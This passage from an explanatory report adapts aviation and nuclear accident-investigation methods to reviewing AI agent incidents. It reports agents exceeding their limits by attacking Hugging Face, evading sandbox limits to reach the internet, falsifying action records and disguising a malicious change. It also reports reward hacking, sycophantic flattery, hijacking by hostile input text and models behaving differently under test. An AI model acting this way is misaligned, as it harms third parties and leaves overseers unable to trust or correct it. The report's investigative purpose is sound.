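| Decision errors | Applies with a new test | Rerun with the suspect fact corrected |
| Perceptual errors | Applies with a new test | Supply the same content in another form, such as text in place of a screenshot |
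| Violations | Applies with a new test | Establish that the rule was in the input and that the model follows it in other runs |
| Technological environment | Applies unchanged | Displays, tools and documentation can mislead a model much as they mislead a person |
| Physical environment | Does not apply | If heat or vibration damages a server or sensor, that is an equipment failure |
| Mental awareness: fixation, overload, habit, missed changes | Applies with a new test | Vary the length of the input, the familiarity of the task or the prominence of the missed fact |
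| State of mind: overconfidence, haste | Applies with a new test | Measure how often the behaviour occurs, without assuming a feeling behind it |
| State of mind: life stress, psychological disorder | Does not apply | The definitions depend on a personal life or a medical diagnosis |
| Adverse physiological states: fatigue, illness, medication | Does not apply | A model has no body |
| Physical or mental limitations | Applies with a new test | Try easier versions of the task to find where the model begins to fail |
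| Crew communication | Applies with a new test | For messages between agents, rerun the receiving agent with the message corrected |
| Personal readiness | Does not apply | Checking the model's version and settings before use is a job for people |
| Unsafe supervision and organisational influences, all seven categories | Applies unchanged | Managers still make these decisions |
| Reward signals in training | Missing | Training can strengthen behaviour that nobody wanted |
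| Hostile text in the input | Missing | Someone may have written the text to take over the agent |
| Correlated failure of copies | Missing | Copies can share a weakness and fail together |
| Behaviour that changes when the model takes the situation for a test | Missing | Test results may not carry over to real use |

Fatigue is the clearest example of a category to drop. Under the Department of Defense guidance, investigators measure it by counting a person's hours awake, asleep and active over the 72 hours before the accident. Bellay and colleagues propose a counterpart for agents: needing more context for a decision than the agent can process. They describe overloaded agents forgetting earlier actions or safety instructions during long tasks, which resembles a tired person's behaviour.

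A tired person recovers with rest, but an overloaded agent left idle overnight would resume with exactly the same input. A fresh session with a short summary might work at once. A reviewer who writes "fatigue" may recommend limiting how long agents run, when the problem is how much text they have to take into account. The Department of Defense's term "task saturation" is a better label. It means having more information than a person can process in the time available. Reviewers can test for something similar in an agent by removing most of the earlier text and running the step again.

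Loose analogies also tend to change meaning. Bellay and colleagues use "lack of assertiveness" in their table to mean that an agent's output is not relevant enough for whatever uses it next, but in their discussion they use it to mean that an agent loses track of one instruction among many. Two reviewers using the list could file quite different failures under the same heading.

Some human-factors categories are easier to establish for a model than for a person. The Department of Defense has a code for change blindness, which applies when people's expectations kept them from noticing something they would easily have seen if directed to it. Investigators have to guess whether a pilot would have seen it, but they can test the refund agent. They can take the 40 conversations in which a customer mentioned still having the parcel, add a sentence drawing attention to the remark, rerun them, and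 count the wrong payments that remain. If nearly all the wrong payments disappear, the agent probably could handle the conflict but had not registered it. The added sentence also hints that the remark is important, so this result would be good evidence of inattention but not proof.

The Department of Defense defines negative habit transfer as reverting to well-learned behaviour from a previous system when the current task calls for something else. Bellay and colleagues mention that a model asked which team the basketball player Klay Thompson plays for may name a former team, even when newer information is available. They compare this to human complacency, but complacency would be hard to test for in a model. Reviewers who treat the error as a habit from training can test for it by replacing Thompson with an invented player, keeping the rest of the supplied information the same and asking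 again. If the model then answers correctly, its earlier mistake probably came from what it had learned about Thompson in training.

Reviewers should also drop the Department of Defense rule that every unsafe act has at least one individual precondition, because it would encourage them to invent a flaw in the agent.

### Four causes that HFACS leaves out

**Reward signals.** HFACS can record a badly designed staff bonus as an organisational influence. A reward in training is different because it alters the model, and the resulting tendency remains after the rewards stop. The OpenAI agent that earned a reward for copying a software library is an example. To identify this cause, reviewers can search the training records for similar episodes and compare versions of the model from before and after the training, though outsiders can rarely do either. If they find it, they should expect the behaviour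 to return wherever a task offers a similar shortcut. Correcting the grader protects future training but doesn't change the existing model, so the developer also has to retrain or replace it.

**Hostile text.** Fraudsters deceive people too, but HFACS barely covers deception by outsiders. The nearest code in the Department of Defense edition covers accidents caused by an outside civilian or an animal, such as a driver running a red light. An agent that reads email or web pages constantly takes in text written by strangers. Reviewers can get unusually direct evidence for this cause, because the text should be in the logs and they can repeat the task without it. A reviewer who recorded only a decision error would focus on the model's judgement, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the developer could also filter the input better, and that someone else could block the agent from sites known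 to contain malicious text.

**Correlated failure of copies.** Companies often have one model check another's work, but this gives less protection when the two make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent and its checker each get 5% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both fail in 0.25% of cases. More generally, if each has error rate p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to about 2.6%, more than ten times the independent figure. With a correlation of 1, the checker catches none of the agent's errors, and both fail in 5% of cases.

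Reviewers can estimate the correlation by giving both models the same cases and counting how often they fail together. If the correlation is high, a second copy of the model is a poor safeguard. A different model may be better, though two models with similar training can share weaknesses. The best check may be one without a model, such as the warehouse's stock count.

**Behaviour under test.** This cause applies to people too, who behave differently when an examiner is in the cockpit. It is more serious for models because developers rely heavily on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones better than chance, though not as well as people could.

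A model that recognises a test may behave unusually well, which makes the results too reassuring. A model that mistakes a real system for a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid. This is one reading of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which the instructions had described a simulation. Reviewers can search reasoning traces for remarks about being in a test, then rerun the task with and without the cues that might suggest one. If the rate of bad behaviour changes, the developer should make its tests more realistic and treat its earlier results with caution.

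This cause also complicates reruns, because a rerun is a kind of test. A reconstructed shop with no other customers and the same order arriving 200 times may not look much like a working business. If the failure rate in reruns is far below the rate in the incident, reviewers should consider whether the model could tell the reruns from the incident.

### Schemes designed for AI agents

Some researchers have started from AI agents instead of adapting a list of human errors. Ezell and colleagues fall somewhere in between. They drew on HFACS and other human-factors methods, along with published examples of AI failures, and arrived at three groups of causes:

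- **System factors** stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular situation. They include the way the user defined the task, the tools and the available information.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures in what the agent does with its inputs. They divide into observation, understanding, decision-making and action.

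Ezell and colleagues illustrate the cognitive errors with an assistant that adds payments to a website. It might make an error of observation, overlooking existing code and planning to duplicate it. It might not understand that subscribers need regular billing. It might decide to build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists. It might also write the right feature but leave out the error handling. Ezell and colleagues use these labels to describe visible behaviour and do not claim that a model thinks as a person does.

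A single incident can have causes from every group. For the refunds, the outdated tool description is a contextual factor, and the agent's conclusion from misleading information is an error of understanding. In the 40 conversations with a conflict, the agent either missed the customer's remark (an error of observation) or gave it too little weight (an error of decision-making). The groups can also overlap. For example, a reward function is part of the system but also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues recommend choosing whichever label best helps to find a remedy. That is sensible for repairing one system, but it makes totals across many incidents harder to interpret.

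Their list includes reward signals and hostile text, but it has no entries for supervision, correlated failures among copies of a model, or behaviour under test. The omission of supervision is surprising because the scheme is based on HFACS, which includes it. They say that the list is not exhaustive and that they can discuss cognitive errors only at a high level because the science of how agents reason is young.

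The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) covers failures in groups of agents working together. Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) after studying about 150 records of such groups at work. It has 14 types of failure in three categories. System design problems include disobeying the task's specification and not recognising when to stop. Misalignment between agents includes withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Verification problems include stopping too early and checking the result badly.

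These labels are concrete, and a reviewer can usually find the relevant message in a transcript. They are less useful for explaining why a failure occurred. "Disobeyed the task specification" would fairly describe the 40 refunds, but it would not show whether the agent had missed the rule or misunderstood it. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism, that MAST does not connect failures to the parts of the system where they arise. The records also came from agents attempting set tasks, so they cannot show which failures cause the most harm in real use.

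Shah and colleagues worked from software faults. They collected 13,602 resolved bug reports and code changes from 40 public projects for building or running agents, then drew a sample of 385 to study by hand. From these they derived 34 types of fault in four groups:

| Group | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | An update to another package breaks the agent |
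| Reasoning and control | 86 | The agent never stops because the stopping rule is wrong |
| Context and memory | 67 | The software cannot read the model's output |
| Tools and integration | 62 | A request to an outside service has the wrong format |

The groups add up to 370 of the 385 faults, and the published counts of symptoms and root causes add up to 352 and 361, but the overall pattern is still clear. The most common root cause, at 28%, was two components expecting different data. Changes in software that the project depended on came next, at about 22%. Only about 7% of the symptoms were odd behaviour by an agent, such as repeating steps or departing from its role.

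That last figure does not show that models rarely misbehave, because Shah and colleagues looked for faults that developers had fixed in code and filtered out reports that nobody could reproduce. An agent that makes a poor decision in 6% of conversations could easily be left out, because its programmers might not be able to reproduce the failure and there might be no line of code to correct. More than half of the sample came from frameworks, the general-purpose kits for building agents, and only 37 of the 385 faults came from finished applications.

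The study is useful for correcting reviewers who begin with the model, since many agent failures turn out to be ordinary software faults. The refund incident is close to the most common type, because the warehouse team and the agent interpreted a field differently. A format check would not have caught the problem, because "returned" was a valid value before and after the change. A developer who responded to the study's survey asked for a clearer distinction between output that breaks a format and output that looks correct but is wrong.

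The 145 developers who completed the survey gave the fault types an average of 3.97 out of 5 for relevance. Most thought the list matched their experience. Those who wanted additions mentioned coordination failures between agents, mishandled requests for human approval, and agents that keep running after finishing the task.

The table compares the schemes on the four causes missing from HFACS and on supervision, which HFACS covers well.

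| Cause | HFACS | Ezell and colleagues | MAST | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signals | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hostile text | No | Yes | No | No, but developers in the survey raised it |
| Correlated copies | No | No | No | No |
| Behaviour under test | No | No | No | No |
| Supervision and management | Yes | No | No | No |

Broader schemes fill some of these gaps. Wang and colleagues' survey of research on agents separates problems within one agent from problems between agents, which include security, misplaced trust and emergent behaviour. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could fail, with the causes, warning signs and controls for each. Its analysis covers attacks, governance and organisational weaknesses such as unclear escalation paths and poor control of changes. The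 warehouse team's Friday update is an example of the latter.

For now, a reviewer would do best to combine schemes. HFACS is strong on supervision and management, and the list by Ezell and colleagues is the most useful for the model and its inputs. The reviewer would have to add categories for correlated copies and behaviour under test.

### Agreement between reviewers

A category is of little use for comparing incidents if two reviewers apply it differently to the same evidence. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which they agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

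κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two reviewers label 100 wrong refunds as errors or violations, and each reviewer uses the two labels equally often. They would agree on 50% of the cases by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means they achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance.

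The correction matters most for rare categories. Suppose instead that each reviewer finds only five violations among the 100 refunds, and that they agree on just one. They still agree on 92 cases, nearly all of which both call errors. Chance agreement is now 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so kappa is only about 0.16. Readers given only the 92% would not know that the reviewers rarely agree on what counts as a violation.

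Reliability results for HFACS vary widely. Wen-Chin Li and Don Harris applied it to 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force and reported kappas from about 0.44 to 0.83, depending on the category. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested a version from the Australian military and concluded that it was unreliable when individuals used it to code incidents. Lv and colleagues suggest that coding is inconsistent partly because factors can overlap across the individual, supervisory and organisational levels. The $100 refund limit is an example of this overlap.

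Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for MAST. This is higher than the range for HFACS, but the two are not directly comparable because the people who labelled the MAST records had worked out the definitions together and revised them where they disagreed. People using the scheme in practice would have only the written definitions and would probably agree less often.

The study of 385 faults also includes kappas, but they measure agreement on selecting and sorting projects, not on classifying faults. Two people deciding which projects counted as agent software began with a kappa of 0.32 and reached 0.83 after discussing their disagreements and refining the criteria. The kappa for sorting the projects by type was 0.86. Two of the researchers classified the faults in batches of 25 and settled differences by discussion, but they report no kappa for this step. The survey's internal consistency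 score of 0.91 measures how consistently developers rated the fault types for relevance, not how well the researchers agreed on classifying faults. Ezell and colleagues have not published a trial in which reviewers apply their categories to the same incidents.

High agreement also does not make a label correct. This matters more as investigators hand the coding to models, as Plioutsias and Sarkar are exploring for HFACS. Two copies of one model might agree on almost every case because they share blind spots, and their high kappa would look like excellent reliability. A better check is to compare the model's labels with those of people who have read the evidence independently, and to report kappa separately for each category.

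## Attitudes, and what replaces them when the operator is a model

Accident investigators often trace a bad decision to the attitude of the person who made it. The best-known list of such attitudes comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which teaches pilots to recognise five hazardous ones in themselves. *Aeronautical Decision-Making*, a chapter of the FAA's handbook for pilots, defines an attitude as a "motivational predisposition to respond to people, situations, or events in a given manner".

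| Attitude | Typical thought | How it shows in a pilot | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-authority | "Don't tell me." | Treats rules as silly or unnecessary | Follow the rules. They are usually right. |
| Impulsivity | "Do it quickly." | Does the first thing that comes to mind | Not so fast. Think first. |
| Invulnerability | "It won't happen to me." | Takes chances, believing that accidents happen to others | It could happen to me. |
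| Macho | "I can do it." | Takes risks to impress people | Taking chances is foolish. |
| Resignation | "What's the use?" | Leaves the action to others, or goes along with unreasonable requests | I'm not helpless. I can make a difference. |

A pilot who notices one of these thoughts should label it hazardous and recite the memorised antidote. To find out which attitudes she is prone to, she can fill in a questionnaire from the FAA's *Aeronautical Decision Making for Student and Private Pilots*. The questionnaire describes ten flying decisions and offers five possible reasons for each.

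The FAA reports that student pilots with this kind of training made about 10 to 50% fewer judgement errors in tests. One operator flying about 400,000 hours a year cut its accident rate by 54% after adopting the training materials. The training also covers stress and risk assessment, so these figures do not isolate the effect of working on attitudes.

If the pilot died in the accident, investigators can't use the questionnaire and have to infer the pilot's attitude from the flight, the pilot's record and colleagues' memories. The FAA gives the example of a pilot who deliberately flew a Beechcraft King Air into moderate to severe icing. He had done so safely many times when the forecast was for ice 2,000 feet above the surface. This time the forecast was for ice from the surface up, but he was in a hurry and missed the difference, and he and his passengers died.

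A reviewer could call this invulnerability or impulsivity on the same evidence. The FAA explains the accident without either word, citing earlier successes, a hurry and an overlooked change in the forecast, and an airline could do something about each of them. Explaining an accident by an attitude inferred only from that accident is circular. Reviewers of a model can test the inference in a way the King Air investigators couldn't, by rerunning the model to see whether the supposed attitude appears again.

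### The five attitudes in turn

The label **anti-authority** describes the July 2026 agents badly, although it has an obvious counterpart in a model that acts outside its stated limits. The agents' instructions were to use one specified vulnerability, with a warning that any other approach would fail. Hundreds of agents ignored this, yet they often deferred to one another. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset, asked for consent on the message board, and dropped the idea after a veto. Reviewers should therefore separately measure how often a model departs from instructions from the system prompt, from the user and from other agents.

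For **impulsivity**, reviewers can count how often a model takes an irreversible step without first checking or asking. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another agent needed to replace a file that belonged to a silent teammate. It tested its own copy, looked up how long an earlier agent had waited in a similar case, and announced a countdown before acting. About 95% of the agents ran on the same research model, so these two probably did too. If so, calling that model either impulsive or cautious would be wrong about one of them.

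**Invulnerability** is a false sense of personal safety, and many of the July agents acted in the opposite way. To gather information for the others, they volunteered for experiments that, by their own written estimates, would probably ruin their chances of completing their tasks. Poor estimation of risk is the part of the category that still applies. One agent saw two waves of machine resets, predicted a third from the interval between them and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but no reset came at the predicted time. Another called off a planned experiment after estimating its risk at above 10% and its possible gain at below 5%.

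The **macho** pilot takes risks to impress people. Wijk and colleagues list nothing like this among the agents' apparent motives. The related tendency worth measuring is persistence, meaning how often a model keeps working on a task it can't complete by permitted means.

**Resignation** covers two tendencies that reviewers should measure separately: abandoning tasks that the model could have finished, and going along with people or other agents when it should object. In July, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none did. One had written that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

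A developer can apply the antidotes to a model only as text, for example by adding "Not so fast. Think first." to a system prompt. The model may then behave better, but the sentence's effect on pilots is not enough reason to assume so. Reviewers can test it by rerunning the task with and without the sentence.

### Turning "overconfident" into a disposition

To replace the adjective with a disposition, reviewers need a rate, the conditions under which it was measured, and a comparison with another model or prompt. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) distinguishes a model's tendencies from its capabilities. For example, a model can have either the tendency or the ability to resist being shut down without having the other. A reviewer who instructs a model to do something harmful and sees it succeed has therefore measured only its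 capability.

Suppose a draft review of the invented refund incident contains the sentence "The agent was overconfident." To test it, the retailer's reviewers assemble 200 conversations in which the order status is "returned" and stock records show whether the warehouse had the goods. They ask the agent to state, before it decides, how likely the warehouse is to have the goods. If its stated probabilities average 95% and the goods were there in 70% of cases, the gap is 25 percentage points. A second model given the same conversations might average 80%, a gap of 10 points. The reviewers can then write that the agent overestimated by 25 points on these conversations, with this prompt, and that another model overestimated by less.

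Whether the agent is overconfident depends on the conditions. In an ordinary week before the status field changed, the goods might have been in the warehouse 98% of the time, and the same agent, still giving 95%, would have been slightly underconfident. In both tests it would trust the status field whatever else it reads. Describing that habit leads to a remedy, such as giving the agent the stock count, whereas calling the agent "overconfident" leads to a request for modesty in the system prompt.

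OpenAI's finding that its product scaffold and system prompt could cut infrastructure attacks more than a hundredfold is a disposition, though an incomplete one. The company changed the two together, so readers cannot tell which mattered. It names the ChatGPT scaffold in one passage and the scaffold from Codex, its coding agent, in another. It also gives only the ratio, and a fall from 50% to 0.5% would leave much more risk than a fall from 1% to 0.01%.

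### GPT-4o and the wish to please

OpenAI's review of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o deals with a fault that most people would describe as an attitude. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In *2nd May 2025*, an entry on his software blog, Willison (2025) wrote that he had found that account thin. He compared OpenAI's follow-up post to a good outage postmortem in which the incident was "an AI personality bug".

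OpenAI's follow-up review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), examines an update that made its model more flattering. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers well. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Memory could also make the flattery worse in some cases.

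Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Neither check was designed to detect flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable test results and user feedback. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

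The trial with users was a weak safeguard for the same reason as the fraud check in the refund case. The new reward and the trial both depended on whether users liked the answers, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. OpenAI overruled the testers, who were the only check without this weakness.

"Eager to please" fairly summarizes how the model behaved, but it would have done little to help anyone repair the model. A disposition, such as a tendency to endorse flawed plans, would be more useful because testers can measure it. They could give both versions the same 500 messages, each describing a plan with an obvious flaw, and count how often each version endorses the plan. Setting a limit on that rate before release would have let the testers express their unease as a number that could be weighed alongside the other metrics.

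### Persistence and impossible tasks

OpenAI's 2026 report describes the July models as persistent and says that they rarely "gave up" on any task. The clearest evidence is that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 out of 898 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Task for task, an unsolved one was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

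(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Wijk and colleagues cite a higher figure from the test's designers, who estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The two figures count different things, because some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be possible but extremely hard, and an agent can produce the correct answer to an impossible task by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got their answers. If the designers' estimate holds for these 898 tasks, at least about 70 that OpenAI counts as solved have no legitimate solution. A reviewer who treated 22% as the share of impossible tasks would then understate how often the test gave agents a task they could not legitimately solve.

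The pattern also appeared outside the test. In May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent worked on it for a long time and eventually tried to reach the internet through the package service. OpenAI found that some tendencies like this grew during training.

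Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI set a higher reasoning effort, which allowed them to write more while working. Longer reasoning may make a model less inclined to respect limits, but a longer run also gives an unchanged model more chances to step outside them. If an agent has probability h of finding and joining the board in any hour, its probability of having joined after t hours is 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ. With h at 1%, that is about 10% after 10 hours and 39% after 50. To separate the two explanations, reviewers would need the rate of joining per hour, or per thousand words of reasoning, at each setting. If the rate is the same at every setting, limiting the length of runs should help in proportion. If it rises with reasoning effort, something about long runs changes the behaviour, and reviewers should look for it in the traces.

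Persistence also makes agents useful on hard problems. Flight Safety Australia's *Pilot attitudes finding balance in the forces* (2020) similarly says of pilots that everyone has the five attitudes in some form and that each has a benefit as well as a hazard. A test of persistence therefore needs both hard but solvable tasks and impossible ones. Reviewers could mix 100 of each and give the agent an approved way to report that a task can't be done. They would then count the impossible tasks it reports and the solvable ones it abandons. A developer that measured only the first count could train a model that gives up on everything difficult.

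### The dispute over "knew" and "wanted"

Reports on AI incidents often use words for mental states. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) includes a scale for how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond the user's intended scope, and Wijk and colleagues write that agents "knew" hacking Hugging Face was out of scope.

Summerfield and colleagues object to this kind of language. They compare research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers do not share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to sign. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and such anecdotes persuaded many scientists that apes could learn language. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

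Summerfield and colleagues dispute, among other claims, Needham and colleagues' conclusion that models which can tell test transcripts from real ones "know" when they are being evaluated. They reply that an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, but nobody would say it knows whether its own computer is indoors. They also doubt that a model has one settled character that could have beliefs and desires, since a prompt can give it many roles. A model's behavior in one role is little evidence of such a character, just as an actor's convincing performance as a gangster is little evidence of what he would do offstage.

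They also want controls. Many experiments give a model two conflicting goals inside a sinister story and report that it sometimes follows the wrong one. Researchers could test the same conflict in a harmless setting, such as an instruction to recommend one dessert and information that another is better. If the model wavers just as often, the original experiment measured how it handles contradictory instructions.

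Part of this critique applies less to the July incident. Summerfield and colleagues wrote in 2025 about staged scenarios, many of which steered the model towards the bad act. In July, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face even though nobody at OpenAI had written a story inviting them to. The conditions still mattered, because the agents were given hacking tasks, safeguards were missing, and sometimes there was no legitimate solution.

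The scale of the attack does not affect the objection to the words themselves. Wijk and colleagues rely mostly on reasoning traces, which do not always reflect what produced an action. They ran automated classifiers over samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that the activity was unintended. They saw no agent conclude that the attack was part of its task. Their evidence on motives is broader but less carefully checked. An AI system tagged the traces of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour, and the investigators had no time to inspect the tags closely. It found interest in the scorer in 97 agents, interest in task solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89, and a wish to help peers in 21.

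The best argument for some mental vocabulary is what the agents did. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, and OpenAI's scorer would have passed any agent that submitted them. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool a check that did not exist, because they had read about one in a paper on the test. A reviewer who knew only how the scorer worked could not have predicted this search. Knowing that the agents "believed" in the check would have let the reviewer predict it, and also that it would continue after they had the answers. "Believed" is useful here because it leads to predictions that the behaviour could contradict, without any claim about experience.

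### What a reviewer can defend writing

The difficulty is greatest in describing a single act. Reviewers of the refund incident might write that the agent "knew" the customer still had the parcel. Suppose the agent pays in 12 of 200 reruns when the customer's remark is in the conversation, and in all 200 when the reviewers delete it. The remark clearly influences the model in most runs, but the reviewers can't tell from this result what happened in the 12 runs where the agent paid anyway. For those, they need a trace in which the agent mentions the conflict before paying, and even then they can safely report only that the agent wrote it.

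| Draft sentence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The agent knew the attack was wrong | The agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and continued |
| The agents wanted the scorer's code | An AI classifier found interest in the scorer in 97 of 100 traces, and people did not check the labels closely |
| The model was eager to please | On the same messages, the updated version endorsed flawed plans more often than the earlier one, with both rates given |
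| The agent was overconfident | On 200 named test conversations, its stated confidence averaged 95% and it was right in 70% |

Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers report, alongside each example of a behaviour, how often it occurred and in what circumstances. Incident reviewers can do this with little extra work if they have the transcripts.

Neutral wording can mislead too. "The agent submitted a change with an inaccurate description" is true of the July agent that disguised a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository, but it sounds like a clerical slip. A reviewer can say that the description concealed what the change did and would have misled anyone who relied on it. Calling the description "deceptive" is defensible, provided the reviewer explains that the word refers to the description's effect and to what the agent wrote about its purpose.

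## Procedure use, and how to tell why an instruction was not followed

An agent that skips a required step may never have had the rule in its input, may have misunderstood it, or may have written it out and then ignored it. These failures can look the same but need different repairs. Investigators in nuclear power and aviation treat them as problems of procedure use, meaning whether and how an operator follows the instructions for a task.

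### Levels of use in nuclear plants and cockpits

Nuclear plants tell workers how closely they must keep to each document. Ameren, the utility that runs the Callaway nuclear plant in Missouri, uses three levels:

- **Continuous use:** The worker has the pages at hand, or is in direct contact with someone who does. She reads each step before performing it, keeps to the written order and marks each step before going on.
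- **Reference use:** The worker has the pages at the worksite and reads a whole section first. She may then perform several steps before going back to check and mark them.
- **Information use:** The worker may rely on memory and leave the document elsewhere, but still has to do what it says.

Technical instructions at Callaway are for continuous use unless the plant specifies otherwise. Workers circle a step's number before performing it and put a slash through the circle afterwards, a practice called placekeeping. They may skip a step on their own authority only if the document offers a choice or the step begins with an "if" condition that is not met. A supervisor must approve any other omission and document the reason.

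A worker who cannot perform a step as written must stop and contact a supervisor. Ameren also tells workers to stop when an expected result doesn't appear, a colleague expresses doubt or something feels wrong. Idaho National Laboratory has a similar rule and warns against both skipping steps because they were unnecessary before and following a procedure "mindlessly". The Department of Energy order *Conduct of Operations* (2026) requires the department's nuclear facilities to have practices for promptly telling supervisors about difficulties with assigned tasks.

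Pilots also use procedures at different levels. In some emergencies they perform the first few actions from memory and then read the rest from a checklist. US flight rules allow the pilot in command to depart from a rule in an emergency, to the extent the emergency requires, so a departure from the written rule is not always a violation.

Sometimes the fault lies in how someone classified the procedure. ABS Group's *Procedure Use Discouraged*, a page from a consultancy's guide to root causes, describes an operator who set valves wrongly and made a tank overflow. He had not taken the procedure with him because it was classified as for reference only and he thought he knew the job. Investigators who looked only at the operator would miss the decision to classify the procedure as reference material.

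### What counts as a procedure for a model

A model's instructions come from several places, and reviewers need to collect all of them.

| Source | Example | How the model has it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "Check identity before changing contact details" | Normally in the input at every step |
| User request | A code freeze, such as the one a Replit agent ignored in 2025 | In the input from the moment the user writes it |
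| Tool documentation | "Call this only after a completed check" | In the input if the scaffold includes it |
| Policy file | A 40-page manual on customer accounts | In the input only after the agent opens it |
| Trained-in rules | Refusing to help with fraud | No text in the input at all |

The last two rows resemble information use. An agent that can choose when to open a policy file is much like the operator who left the valve procedure behind, so an essential check should not be only in that file. A company could approximate continuous use by having the scaffold supply one step at a time and do the placekeeping itself. The agent's own marks would be weaker evidence, since some agents in the July 2026 attack falsified records of their actions.

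Instructions also differ in how easily a reviewer can tell whether the agent followed them. Ezell and colleagues contrast a request for "a three-sentence summary" with one for "a concise summary". A reviewer can check the first by counting sentences, but two reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether a summary is concise.

### The instruction hierarchy

An instruction hierarchy determines which instruction a model should follow when instructions conflict. Ezell and colleagues attribute the idea to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues. The system prompt takes priority over the user's request and over text from tools, such as a web page or an email. Developers generally put some rules learned in training above all of these. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, includes company rules that neither a business using the model nor its customers can override.

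Developers train models to respect this order, but the training does not always work. Ezell and colleagues describe a car dealership's agent that does unrelated research for a user even though its system prompt reads "you are a car salesman bot". They present this as a badly resolved conflict, but a reviewer might hesitate to call it a breach because the prompt gives the agent a role without forbidding anything.

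If an agent finds the company's policy manual through a search tool, the text arrives by the same route as a stranger's web page. A model that has learned to distrust instructions from tools may then give the manual too little weight. Reviewers should therefore record how each instruction reached the model as well as its wording.

### Five questions for the reviewer

Reviewers can work through five questions about the instruction and the moment at which the agent acted.

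1. **Was the instruction in the input at that moment?** Reviewers need the exact text that the scaffold sent for that step, because software may shorten a long conversation and drop a rule along the way. If the rule was absent, the finding is *missing*. A trained-in rule leaves no text to look for, so they have to check the developer's published rules and whether the model follows the rule in other runs.
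2. **Did it apply?** If the wording does not cover the case, the agent did not break the rule. When the company clearly meant to cover it, the rule it needed was *missing*.
3. **Did another instruction conflict with it?** If the two have equal rank, or nobody specified a ranking, the finding is *conflicting*. If the other instruction ranks lower, the hierarchy settles the matter.
4. **Could the agent carry it out with the tools it had?** Ezell and colleagues imagine a support agent that bases its advice on a customer's order history but sometimes cannot get it, because the service limits the number of requests. A rule that the agent must always consult the history would then be *unworkable*.
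5. **Does the record show that the agent recognised the rule and knew it was departing from it?** If so, the finding is *knowingly broken*. If the trace shows a wrong interpretation, or the agent seems to have overlooked the rule, the finding is *misread*.

The fifth question has two parts because recognising a rule is not enough to make breaking it a violation. An agent might write that it must check the customer's identity, turn to correcting a postcode, and then save the change without the check, which resembles a lapse. A trace that never mentions the rule is also ambiguous, so reviewers can rerun the step with the rule repeated immediately before it to see whether the agent had overlooked the rule.

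The tianpan.co blog post *The Postmortem Template With No Row for the Model's Inference* describes an agent that was dealing with a stuck queue and read the correct runbook, a set of instructions for handling a fault. The agent decided that the symptoms matched a different fault and ran the recovery script for that one. The review blamed the runbook's wording and recommended tightening it. This is a single engineer's recollection, but it shows how a review form can lead its author to the wrong finding. The post suggests recording what the agent inferred, what it should have inferred and which signal it missed.

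Reviewers should answer all five questions even if an early answer seems to settle the case, because one act can have several explanations. For example, an agent may knowingly break a rule that was also unworkable. By the nuclear standard, it should have stopped and reported the problem, so the bad rule partly explains the failure but does not excuse the agent's action.

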